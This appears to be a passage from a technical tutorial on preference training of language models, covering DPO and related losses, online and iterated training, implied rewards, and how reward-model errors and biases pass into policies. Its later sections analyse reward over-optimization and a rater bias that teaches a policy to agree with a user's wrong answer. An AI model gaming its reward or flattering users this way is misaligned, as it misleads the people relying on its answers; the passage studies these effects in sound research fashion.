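Ties arise mostly with LLM judges. If a judge scores eight responses 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 and 2, four of the 28 pairs are ties and 24 remain. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest still works, because only one response has the top score and only one has the bottom. When several share the top score, a developer can choose one at random, as in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, or take the one closest in length to the rejected response. Matching on length requires no extra scoring and reduces a superficial difference between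 the two.

The same idea lies behind LLM-jp-4's limit of 1.5 on the ratio of token lengths. Suppose the responses scoring 3.1, 0.8 and −1.5 have 600, 450 and 150 tokens, respectively. The usual pair, 3.1 and −1.5, has a length ratio of 4 and exceeds the limit. Pairing the 3.1 response with the 0.8 response gives a length ratio of 1.33 and a score margin of 2.3, so the prompt can be kept rather than dropped.

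A limit on the length ratio within each pair doesn't remove length bias from the dataset. If the chosen response were 1.4 times as long as the rejected one in every pair, all the pairs would pass, and the policy would still learn to write longer answers. The developer should also measure how often the chosen response is longer. If that share is far above half, dropping some of those pairs at random will lower it.

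## Training on the ranked data, once or in repeated rounds

A reward model might score the chosen response 0.2 points above the rejected one in one preference pair and 3 points above it in another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would agree with the first label 55% of the time and with the second 95% of the time. DPO trains on both pairs in the same way. Other losses use more of the reward model's output, but they also pass on more of its mistakes.

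To compare them, write

$$A = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$$

for how far the policy has shifted toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one since training began. At the start, $A = 0$. When $A = 2$, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times what they were under the reference policy.

### Losses that keep only the order

In this notation, the DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta A)$. It falls as $A$ grows and never quite reaches zero. The SLiC-HF method uses a hinge instead, which Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, write as

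$$\max(0,\; 1 - \beta A)$$

The hinge loss reaches zero at $A = 1/\beta$, and the pair has no effect beyond that point. Identity preference optimization uses a squared loss, $(A - 1/(2\beta))^2$, which also penalizes the policy for raising $A$ above $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the hinge loss reaches zero at $A = 10$ and the squared loss is lowest at $A = 5$, regardless of the margin.

SimPO does without a reference policy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and trains the chosen one to lead by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

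$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Averaging over tokens keeps long responses from dominating. The developer also no longer needs a second model in memory. The constant $\gamma$, often called a margin, is the same for every pair and does not depend on the rater's scores.

### Losses for ranked lists

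A list loss takes all the candidates for a prompt at once. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response out of all N, then the next best out of the remaining N − 1, and so on. If $s_k$ is the policy's own score for the response that the rater ranked $k$th, the ranking part of the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

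PRO uses the average log-probability per token as $s_k$. With two responses and $s_k = \beta\Delta(y_k)$, the formula is the DPO loss.

This loss still ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, which does more harm when the list is long. Under the same model of choice, a person would reproduce the exact order of the previous section's eight responses only 0.3% of the time, yet the loss treats that order as certain. For the thinned list of four (3.1, 1.9, 0.8 and −1.5), the figure is 47%. If these four start with equal policy scores, the initial pushes are +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so the loss pushes hardest on the last response, lowering it, and hardly moves the third.

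RRHF's ranking loss is zero unless a lower-ranked response has a higher average log-probability than a higher-ranked one. RRHF also adds a supervised fine-tuning loss on the best response. LiPO's main variant weights each pair in the list by the gap between the two responses' labels and by the responses' positions in the ranking, so it keeps some of the score information that a ranking alone discards.

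### Losses that use the score difference

The simplest way to use a margin $m$ is to subtract it inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta A - \tau m)$$

The coefficient $\tau$ sets how much the margin counts, and $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. Reward distillation goes further and trains the policy to reproduce the margin itself:

$$(\beta A - m)^2$$

REBEL uses nearly the same squared loss but measures $A$ from the current policy and repeats the step as the policy changes. The table shows what each loss does with the two pairs when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$.

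| Loss | Starting loss, margin 0.2 | Starting loss, margin 3 | Lowest loss, margin 0.2 | Lowest loss, margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.69 | No finite $A$ | No finite $A$ |
| SLiC-HF hinge | 1 | 1 | $A \geq 10$ | $A \geq 10$ |
| DPO with margin | 0.80 | 3.05 | No finite $A$ | No finite $A$ |
| Reward distillation | 0.04 | 9 | $A = 2$ | $A = 30$ |

With the margin subtracted, the initial push is 1.7 times as strong for the clear case as for the near-tie, and with reward distillation it is 15 times as strong. Reward distillation is also the only loss in the table whose minimum matches the solution to the original reward-and-drift problem, where $A$ equals the reward difference divided by $\beta$.

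The same property makes it sensitive to the rater's scale. If a new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, every target doubles, as though the developer had halved $\beta$. One badly misjudged response can also do more damage. If the rater overrates a response by 3 points, the target for $A$ is off by 30, whereas under DPO the error can at most reverse the preferences in that response's pairs.

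Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) avoids the scale problem by replacing each score with the share $F$ of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalizing constant that DPO had to cancel has a simple value, $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. QRPO can then set a target for a single response, $\Delta(y) = F/\beta - \log Z$, without needing a pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best response should become about 10 times as likely and the median one about one-fifteenth as likely. But where scores are crowded, a score gap of 0.2 can cover many ranks, so two nearly equal answers may still get very different targets.

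The evidence that margins help is only suggestive. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with margins and compared it with the same model trained with ordinary DPO. A Skywork reward model scored the margin-trained policy's response higher on 68% of 400 test prompts and 65% of 800, counting ties as half. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rates were 21.6% with margins, 16.4% with DPO and 15.3% with SimPO. However, the margin method also averaged over response length and learned a separate noise scale for each prompt, so the gain isn't due to margins alone. The margins came from human annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred one response, which may be more reliable than a reward model's score gaps.

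In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an AI rater's scores to weight supervised fine-tuning on fresh samples. They found that an AI's scores agreed with people more often than its pairwise preferences did, and their method outperformed online training on binary AI preferences. A margin loss is worth trying if the reward model's agreement with people rises steadily with the margin. If agreement doesn't rise, the margins are mostly noise and DPO is safer.

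### What β does with rater-made labels

In the exact solution behind DPO, $\beta$ sets how far the optimal policy lies from the reference policy. The mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives this solution in logarithmic form. Each point of reward adds $1/\beta$ to a response's log-probability before normalization, which is 10 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 when $\beta = 0.01$. When a frozen reward model labels the pairs, the DPO loss has no finite optimum, so $\beta$ determines only how soon the gradient from a pair fades.

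The push on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta A)$. This table shows how much of the initial push remains as the policy moves:

| | $A = 10$ | $A = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.3% | Almost none |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 54% | 9.5% |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 95% | 85% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, a pair has little effect once the policy has clearly learned it. At $\beta = 0.01$, the loss hardly restrains the policy over this range, so the policy stays near its starting point mainly because of the learning rate and the number of steps. Lowering $\beta$ and training for longer both let the policy move further from its starting point, so a developer who does both at once can't tell which one changed the results.

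Settings vary widely. The LLM-jp-4 developers used $\beta = 0.5$ and two passes over the data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose between 0.01 and 0.1 for each model and method, and trained for a single pass over 9,600 pairs (300 steps of 32) at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

Repeated rounds add a further choice. Some developers make the latest policy the new reference policy after every round. If each round reached its exact optimum for the same reward, the result after $T$ rounds would be

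$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference policy is reset to the current policy before each round, three rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ would move the policy as far as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. Keeping the original reference policy avoids this because every round then has the same optimum. Real training doesn't reach these optima, but resetting the reference policy still limits only how far the policy moves in each round, not how far it moves in total.

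### One round, several rounds or fresh pairs at every step

In a single offline round, every pair comes from the starting policy, but the policy can change a lot during training. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an Anthropic reinforcement learning experiment in which a response's probability under the trained policy, divided by its probability under the initial policy, averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Data collected at the start provides little information about responses that were so improbable then.

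Repeated training on the same pairs does not reliably improve a model. Chen and colleagues took two models that had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr and a Llama-3 model, and trained them further on a sample of the same data. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 13.4% after one extra round, then fell to 5.0% after a second. The Llama-3 model improved in both rounds, from 18.2% to 20.2% and then to 21.0%.

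Iterated DPO instead samples from the latest policy before each round. Dong and colleagues wrote their report to make this procedure reproducible with open data, because most open projects in early 2024 still trained offline. Their general scheme trains each round on all the pairs collected so far, and the two responses in a pair may come from different versions of the policy.

Dong and colleagues trained their reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on a mixture of open preference datasets. On the original RewardBench, it ordered 99.4% of ordinary chat comparisons correctly, but only 65.1% of the difficult ones. A variant trained to compare two responses directly did about as well on chat and better on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%). They report strong results for the final policy on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. They also cite an earlier project in which a reward model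 with 0.4 billion parameters was used in iterated training that reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, so a useful reward model can be much smaller than the policy.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that iterated DPO consistently had a higher win rate over the SFT model than offline DPO did. The paper's goal is to get this benefit without the expense of generating and labeling new responses every round. That expense depends mostly on the rater. Ko and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4 labels for one iterated method at $34,000, while a reward model run on the developer's own hardware adds little to the cost of sampling.

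Fully online training makes new pairs at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual version, which repeats sampling, scoring and pairing before each DPO step. The policy never trains on stale data, but generation, rating and training must run together. Iterated DPO is a compromise that lets the developer do each stage in bulk. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that such methods are only partially online, because they collect data in batches after each update.

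*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes online AI feedback, the best-known early version of online training. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt and an LLM judge picks the better one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, shows that the method works with the DPO, hinge or squared loss, since only the source of the pairs changes. Guo and colleagues found that online AI feedback outperformed both offline preference training and RLHF in human evaluations on several tasks. They could also steer the policy by changing the judge's instructions, which an existing dataset doesn't allow.

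Ko and colleagues later tested a version of the method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using a Mistral-based reward model in place of the LLM judge. These are win rates with Claude 3 as the judge:

| Training | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 56.7% | 59.7% |
| Iterated DPO | 63.0% | 59.6% |
| Online, fresh pairs at each step | 64.6% | 59.5% |

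On the dialogue data, most of the gain came from moving to several rounds, and fresh pairs at every step added only 1.6 points. On summaries, neither change made any difference, possibly because the SFT model already wrote summaries close to the best available. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh sampling matters little in that case. A developer can start with two or three rounds and move to fully online training only if the second round brings a clear improvement.

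### Online DPO against reinforcement learning

Online DPO and PPO take the same inputs, fresh samples and a reward model, so they can be compared directly. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) compared them in *D2PO* on four artificial tasks with a known gold reward. They collected 50,000 gold preferences for each task. Offline DPO trained directly on these preferences, while PPO and online DPO both used a fixed reward model trained on them. Higher values are better in every row.

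| What the gold reward measures | Offline DPO | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different nouns | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Number of words used from a list of 30 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Text likelier under a large model than a small one | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Correctness of arithmetic steps | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

Online DPO did best on all four tasks, and PPO did worse than offline DPO on two of them. This is compatible with Ivison and colleagues' finding that PPO did slightly better than DPO, because they used offline DPO and some of PPO's advantage may have come from its fresh samples. But three of the four tasks used a policy with 125 million parameters, and the arithmetic task used one with 1.3 billion. PPO is also hard to tune, and a better-tuned run might have matched online DPO. The experiment gives a reason to try online DPO before setting up PPO, but it is weak evidence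 of how the two would compare on a large model today.

### When the policy moves away from the rater's training data

Sampling new responses each round keeps the preference pairs up to date with the policy, but if the reward model is frozen, it scores responses that are increasingly unlike its training data.

Singhal and colleagues measured this effect by sampling pairs from the current policy at intervals during online DPO and checking how often the fixed reward model agreed with the gold reward. Agreement generally declined during training. It fell furthest on the word-list and arithmetic tasks, where it was around 50% at some points. The policy was then training on nearly random labels, even though the reward model had been trained on 50,000 gold preferences. The reward model's accuracy on the original responses would not have revealed the problem.

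D2PO keeps training the reward model as the policy changes. Most steps are ordinary online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses and the reward model labels them. At set intervals, a gold rater (a person or a stronger model) labels a small batch of recent pairs, and these labels update both the reward model and the policy. The reward model is never trained on its own labels, so it can't reinforce its own mistakes that way. Choosing the pairs with the smallest score gaps for gold labeling worked about as well as choosing pairs at random.

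On the artificial tasks, Singhal and colleagues gave each method the same total number of gold labels. Spreading the labels over training produced much better policies than using them all at the start. On one task, D2PO needed 100 new gold labels to reach the reward that training on gold labels alone reached with 300. On arithmetic, the advantage was less clear. The refreshed reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses stayed above chance, and on some tasks it improved.

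For a realistic test, Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 500 new preferences from GPT-4, at a cost of about $60. D2PO reached a higher GPT-4 score than the other methods. Results were mixed on AlpacaEval 2.0, which played no part in the training. The starting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 7.3%. D2PO reached 8.3% with GPT-4 as the gold rater but fell to 6.3% with the Eurus reward model in that role. Online DPO on labels straight from Eurus reached 10.4%. Singhal and colleagues attribute the lack of a pattern to their gold raters measuring something different from AlpacaEval. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves little evidence that refreshing the rater improves general chat.

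A developer who trains in rounds can label some of the new policy's responses before each round and add them to the reward model's training data. A developer with no budget for new labels can at least rerun the test on the policy's own samples to see whether the reward model still works.

### Using the policy's own implied reward

Another answer is to use a rater that changes with the policy. A policy trained with DPO assigns every response an implied reward, $\beta\,\Delta(y)$, which is high if training has made the response more likely. The developer can compute this reward from two sets of log-probabilities, without a separate reward model or new labels.

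Chen and colleagues built a method called DICE on this idea. It starts with a policy already trained with DPO on human or AI preferences. The policy writes 16 responses per prompt, the implied reward ranks them, and the highest and lowest form a pair for the next round of DPO. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 19.0% after one round and 20.7% after two. The Llama-3 model's rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%. Prompting the same policies to judge their own responses did worse, with win rates after two rounds of 14.1% for Zephyr and 21.8% for Llama-3. Arena-Hard scores also rose, which is reassuring because Chen and colleagues had chosen some of their settings using AlpacaEval 2 results.

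DICE made two important additions: a length penalty and a mix of original preference pairs with the new ones. The implied reward strongly favored long answers, and chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each character, set so that the average difference in length is close to zero. In a one-round test on Zephyr without any old data, the penalty raised the win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%, so almost all the improvement over the starting policy depended on it. Doubling the penalty cut the average response to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%. In the Zephyr experiments, an equal mix of old and new pairs worked best.

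DICE's gains did not continue beyond three rounds. This is unsurprising, since DICE adds no outside information about which responses are good. It applies what the policy learned from the original labels to new responses, so errors in the implied reward carry over from one round to the next. Singhal and colleagues tried something similar, having the policy label its own pairs between batches of gold labels. This method failed to converge on two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third, though it did best on the fourth. A separate rater trained only on gold labels was more dependable.

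*SeRA* uses the implied reward more cautiously. The first round is ordinary DPO on an existing dataset. In the next two, Ko and colleagues keep the 70% of original pairs with the widest implied margins and fill the remaining 30% with pairs from the policy's own samples, again choosing the widest. To keep a bias from one round from deciding the ranking alone, they average the implied rewards of the last two rounds:

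$$r_t(x,y) = 0.7\,\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} + 0.3\,\log\frac{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-3}(y \mid x)}$$

In the TinyLlama comparison, *SeRA* reached win rates of 66.1% on the dialogue data and 62.7% on summaries, higher than online training with a reward model. Selecting from the original pairs, with no new responses, gave 65.4% and 61.0%, so much of the benefit came from dropping doubtful pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the same number of pairs, *SeRA* had a win rate of 19.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, no better than iterated DPO's 19.7%. Generating about seven times as many new pairs raised *SeRA*'s win rate to 27.3%. On TinyLlama, increasing the new pairs from two to three times the size of the original dataset slightly reduced the win rate.

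### Why implied rewards generalize less well

An ordinary reward model and an implied one can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, differing only in where the score comes from. Yet earlier studies found that implied rewards usually rank unseen responses less accurately. A natural guess is that the implied reward is harder to learn, because raising the reward of a correct answer also means making the policy more likely to write it.

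In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested that guess on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The implied reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the ordinary reward model's 98.0%, although the policy behind it could not produce any valid routes. To score routes correctly, the policy needs only to make valid ones somewhat more likely than before, and a route that started out extremely unlikely can remain so.

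They explain the difference by how each reward depends on wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings have similar representations. Training it to score one answer higher therefore tends to raise the scores of paraphrases. An implied reward is a sum of token log-probabilities. Making one word more likely takes probability from the words that could have replaced it, so training on an answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

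The effect was most extreme in a small experiment by Razin and colleagues, who trained both kinds of reward model to score four phrases expressing agreement above four expressing disagreement. Both learned the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model still scored agreement higher every time, while the implied reward did so only about 2% of the time.

The results on larger datasets, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, are less lopsided:

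| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

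The implied reward does worst when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. It does as well or better when the subject changes, which the explanation doesn't account for.

DICE provides a counterexample on a policy's own samples. Chen and colleagues compared several raters' choices with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implied reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. The result may differ from Razin and colleagues' because Zephyr wrote both responses in each pair, which may have made differences in wording smaller. It is also possible that GPT-4o and the implied reward both favor long answers, which would raise their agreement without making either more accurate. Human labels on the same pairs could distinguish these explanations.

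The gap can also be a reason to sample again when a separate reward model is available. DPO teaches the policy an implied ranking from the reward model's labels, and on general chat that ranking is likely to generalize less well to new responses than the reward model's own. Labeling fresh samples with the reward model can then correct the policy's ranking errors, provided the policy hasn't changed so much that the reward model is also unreliable on its responses.

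## How the rater's errors pass into the policy

If a rater orders a quarter of pairs wrongly, the harm to the policy depends on what those errors have in common. Random flips have no pattern, as when an annotator presses the wrong key. A systematic bias favors the same kind of response on prompt after prompt, such as the longer one. Selection error arises because the procedure picks the highest-scoring candidate, and a response is more likely to score highest if the rater has overrated it.

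### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

Suppose nine people judge a pair independently, each with a 75% chance of being right. Their majority is right 95% of the time. A frozen reward model that is also 75% accurate would score the pair identically all nine times, so repeating the judgment wouldn't improve its accuracy. An LLM judge that samples its verdicts may vary between runs, but averaging them reduces only that variation and leaves the judge's bias in place.

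Even with one label per pair, random mistakes cancel across a large dataset. In 10,000 pairs where length is unrelated to quality, a rater that makes random mistakes prefers the longer response about 50% of the time, give or take one percentage point. If a biased rater raises that to 55%, the extra 5 points are ten standard errors, and collecting more pairs only makes the pattern easier for the policy to learn.

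Random flips mostly weaken the training signal. Suppose they reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a group of pairs that the policy can't tell apart. The DPO loss is then lowest at

$$\beta A = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

where $A$ is again the policy's shift toward the chosen response. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that gives $A = 11$, whereas perfectly consistent labels leave the loss with no finite minimum. So random flips hold the policy back but don't send it in a wrong direction.

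*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how noisy labels affect reward models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the gold rater and labeled up to 300,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models. In one arm, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold order. The best gold reward that selection could reach still grew with the amount of data, along a curve of nearly the same shape as without the noise. This result doesn't show how much the noise lowered quality. Bradley-Terry noise also falls mostly on near-ties, where a wrong label does little harm.

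Training a reward model on many human labels averages out some of the errors in those labels. Once the model is frozen, its remaining errors are a fixed function of the prompt and the response. Some depend on the exact wording of one response, so the policy learns no recurring pattern from them. Others depend on a feature that many responses share, and these accumulate as the policy trains.

Whether a rater's errors follow a pattern can matter more than how often it errs. Suppose a rater judges quality perfectly, except that it adds one point (one standard deviation of quality) to any response with a worthless closing summary, which the policy writes in 20% of its samples. This rater orders 92% of random pairs correctly. But if the developer samples five responses and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest, the summary appears in 41% of the chosen responses and only 6% of the rejected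 ones, so training on these pairs teaches the policy to write it more often. A rater that is right only 75% of the time but whose errors have no pattern doesn't teach this habit, because the summary appears in 20% of both the chosen and the rejected responses.

### Error that selection produces

Selection error arises even when the rater has no bias at all. Write a response's score as

$$s = q + e$$

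where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the rater's error, both independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the quality to expect from a given score, which in this case is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

On average, half of a score's excess over the mean is therefore quality and half is error. For two responses drawn at random, the difference in score has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with the difference in quality. Both differences are normal with mean zero, so they have the same sign 75% of the time. This gives the rater a static accuracy of 75%, close to the agreement between real raters and people given in earlier sections.

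The best of five random responses has an average quality of 1.16. The response with the highest score has an average score of 1.64, of which 0.82 is quality and 0.82 is error. Selecting by score therefore achieves about 70% of the improvement that a perfect rater would, and the average score is twice the actual improvement.

By symmetry, the lowest-scoring response has an average score of −1.64, so the average margin between it and the highest-scoring response is 3.29. Given a margin $m$, the difference in quality is normal with mean $m/2$ and standard deviation 1, so the chosen response is truly better with probability $\Phi(m/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 95% at the average margin and averages about 92% across the full spread of margins.

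A rater that is right about 75% of random pairs can produce a dataset with 92% correct labels. More samples improve the labels further: with 16, the average margin is 5.0, and a label at that margin is right 99% of the time. But the error in the chosen response's score also rises, from 0.82 to 1.25. A label is correct whenever the chosen response is even slightly better, no matter how much of its lead is error. The policy can't reproduce errors that have no pattern, but if the errors do have one, labels that are almost all correct can still teach the policy that pattern.

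If the reward model makes the same error on every response to a prompt, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another to get the margin. An error that affects only some of the responses, such as a bonus for a closing summary, changes the margins between those responses and the rest.

### Rare errors that are very large

Normally distributed errors do relatively little harm because large ones are extremely rare. Some raters have heavier-tailed errors, so large mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a rater scores 99 responses in 100 perfectly, but the hundredth contains text that wrongly raises its score by 10 to 100 points. This rater is right on 99% of random pairs. The table compares the expected quality of its top-scoring response with that of the rater with normal errors.

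| Samples per prompt | Normal errors, 75% accurate | Rare large errors, 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The quality of the top-ranked response keeps rising as more responses are sampled if the rater's errors are normal, but rises at first and then collapses if the errors are rare and large. The collapse happens because a set of 400 responses almost always contains at least one that the rater badly overrates. A test on a few hundred random pairs would rank the rater with rare large errors far above the one with normal errors.

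A KL penalty doesn't always prevent the collapse. Suppose training raises a response's probability from $p$ to $\varepsilon$, a small but noticeable share of the output. The penalty is roughly $\beta\varepsilon\ln(\varepsilon/p)$ and the score gained is $\varepsilon$ times the overrating, so the change raises the training objective if the overrating exceeds $\beta\ln(\varepsilon/p)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that threshold is $11.5\beta$ for a one-in-a-million response and $25\beta$ for a one-in-a-trillion response. If the rater's errors are normally distributed, overratings that rare are about 4.8 and 7.0 standard deviations, so the threshold grows faster than the error and eventually exceeds it. If errors instead double each time they become ten times rarer, they reach 64 and 4,096. They then eventually exceed the threshold for any $\beta$, and the policy can get a high score from a few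 terrible responses while staying close to the reference policy on the rest.

DPO limits the damage in a single round because it ignores how much the reward model overrates a response. With five samples per prompt, a fault in 1% of responses reaches the chosen side in 5% of pairs. Repeated rounds are more dangerous. If each round taught the policy to match its previous best of five in a single attempt, the fault would appear in 5% of responses after one round, 22% after two, 72% after three and nearly all of them after four. Real training doesn't improve the policy that much per round, but a fault that starts out rare may still become common.

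### A bias in the DPO optimum

Now let the rater's score be $q(y) + b f(y)$, where $f$ measures a feature such as length and $b$ is the size of the bias. Putting this score into the exact solution behind DPO gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{q(y)/\beta}\; e^{b f(y)/\beta}$$

The bias multiplies each response's probability by its own factor, and dividing by $\beta$ magnifies the bias. Suppose the rater adds 0.1 points for every 100 tokens, which is small compared with ordinary differences between responses. Suppose also that response lengths under the reference policy are normally distributed, with a mean of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and are unrelated to quality. The middle column compares two equally good responses that were equally likely to begin with.

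| $\beta$ | Odds of the response that is 300 tokens longer | Average length under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 | 420 tokens |
| 0.1 | 20 to 1 | 500 tokens |
| 0.05 | 403 to 1 | 600 tokens |

At first, lowering $\beta$ increases quality in the same way it increases length. But once nearly all of the policy's answers to a prompt are correct, lowering $\beta$ further can add little quality while still adding length.

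A frozen rater labels a given pair the same way every time, so a small bias affects the labels more than its size suggests. If two responses are equally good but the rater scores one 0.1 points higher for its length, the longer one should win 52% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, but it wins every time. When many of a policy's samples are about equally good, even a slight bias can decide a large share of the labels. Requiring a minimum score margin removes the pairs in which a bias this small alone decides the winner, but not those in which it adds to a real difference in quality.

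### Evidence of bias in trained policies

Length bias is the best understood of these errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Park and colleagues (2024) in which responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, while the true win rate stopped improving. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the measured gain from preference training to length. The DICE experiments in the previous section are the closest to the procedure here because Zephyr ranked its own samples. Almost all of its improvement depended on correcting a preference for long answers.

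Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much response length accounts for the change in a policy. For policies trained on Reddit summaries, they sampled responses to new prompts and fitted a straight line between each response's length and its implied reward. Length explained far more of the change in a 1-billion-parameter policy than in policies with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It also explained more when $\beta$ held the policy close to the reference. This is consistent with the formula, under which a lower $\beta$ increases the effect of a bias, because the formula gives the size of the length effect, while the fit gives length's share of everything the policy learned. A policy that can change only a little appears to learn simple features first, so a high $\beta$ does not guarantee that the policy will avoid a length bias.

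A rater's preference for agreement is harder to detect than a preference for length because it depends on the prompt. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters and reward models favor responses that match the user's views. Suppose a user writes that the answer to a problem is 12 and asks for confirmation, when the correct answer is 15. A policy sampled eight times may agree in some responses and correct the user in others. A biased rater can then rank a response that agrees above one that corrects, so the wrong answer becomes the chosen response. Token counts won't reveal this error, and many such prompts have no answer key.

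The most recent example is the phrase "rather than", which Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found about seven times as often in 2026 language-technology papers as in those from 2019. To test whether reward models favor the phrase, they took 424 sentences containing it and replaced each "rather than" clause with one of the same length that drew no contrast. Four Skywork reward models scored the original higher in 67% to 71% of cases, by 0.26 to 1.13 points on average. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1.13-point lead gives a response a 76% chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal one. The 1.13-point lead came from a Llama-based model in the series that led RewardBench 2, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out such a bias.

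Human raters also preferred responses with the phrase. At equal length, these responses had 24% higher odds of being chosen in one dataset of human judgments and 37% higher odds in another. In two datasets labeled by GPT-4-class judges, the odds were 9% higher in one and no different in the other.

However, a rater's bias may not pass into the policy, so the policy has to be checked for it separately. Zamaraeva and colleagues could compare training stages for only one policy, Tülu 3 8B. They had its checkpoints from before and after DPO write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. With 2026 abstracts, the phrase appeared 0.44 times per 1,000 words before DPO and 0.22 times after. With 2019 abstracts, it appeared 0.04 times before and 0.09 times after. The counts are small, but they give no sign that DPO added the habit, possibly because the judge behind Tülu 3's preference data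 favored the phrase only slightly. Recent commercial models use the phrase heavily, and the researchers suspect that preference training is the cause, but outsiders can't inspect that training.

### Over-optimization against a reward model

All of these errors can contribute to over-optimization, in which the rater's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring it takes so many judgments that collecting them from people would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold rater labeled 100,000 pairs of policy responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each one. They used best-of-N selection and PPO, not DPO.

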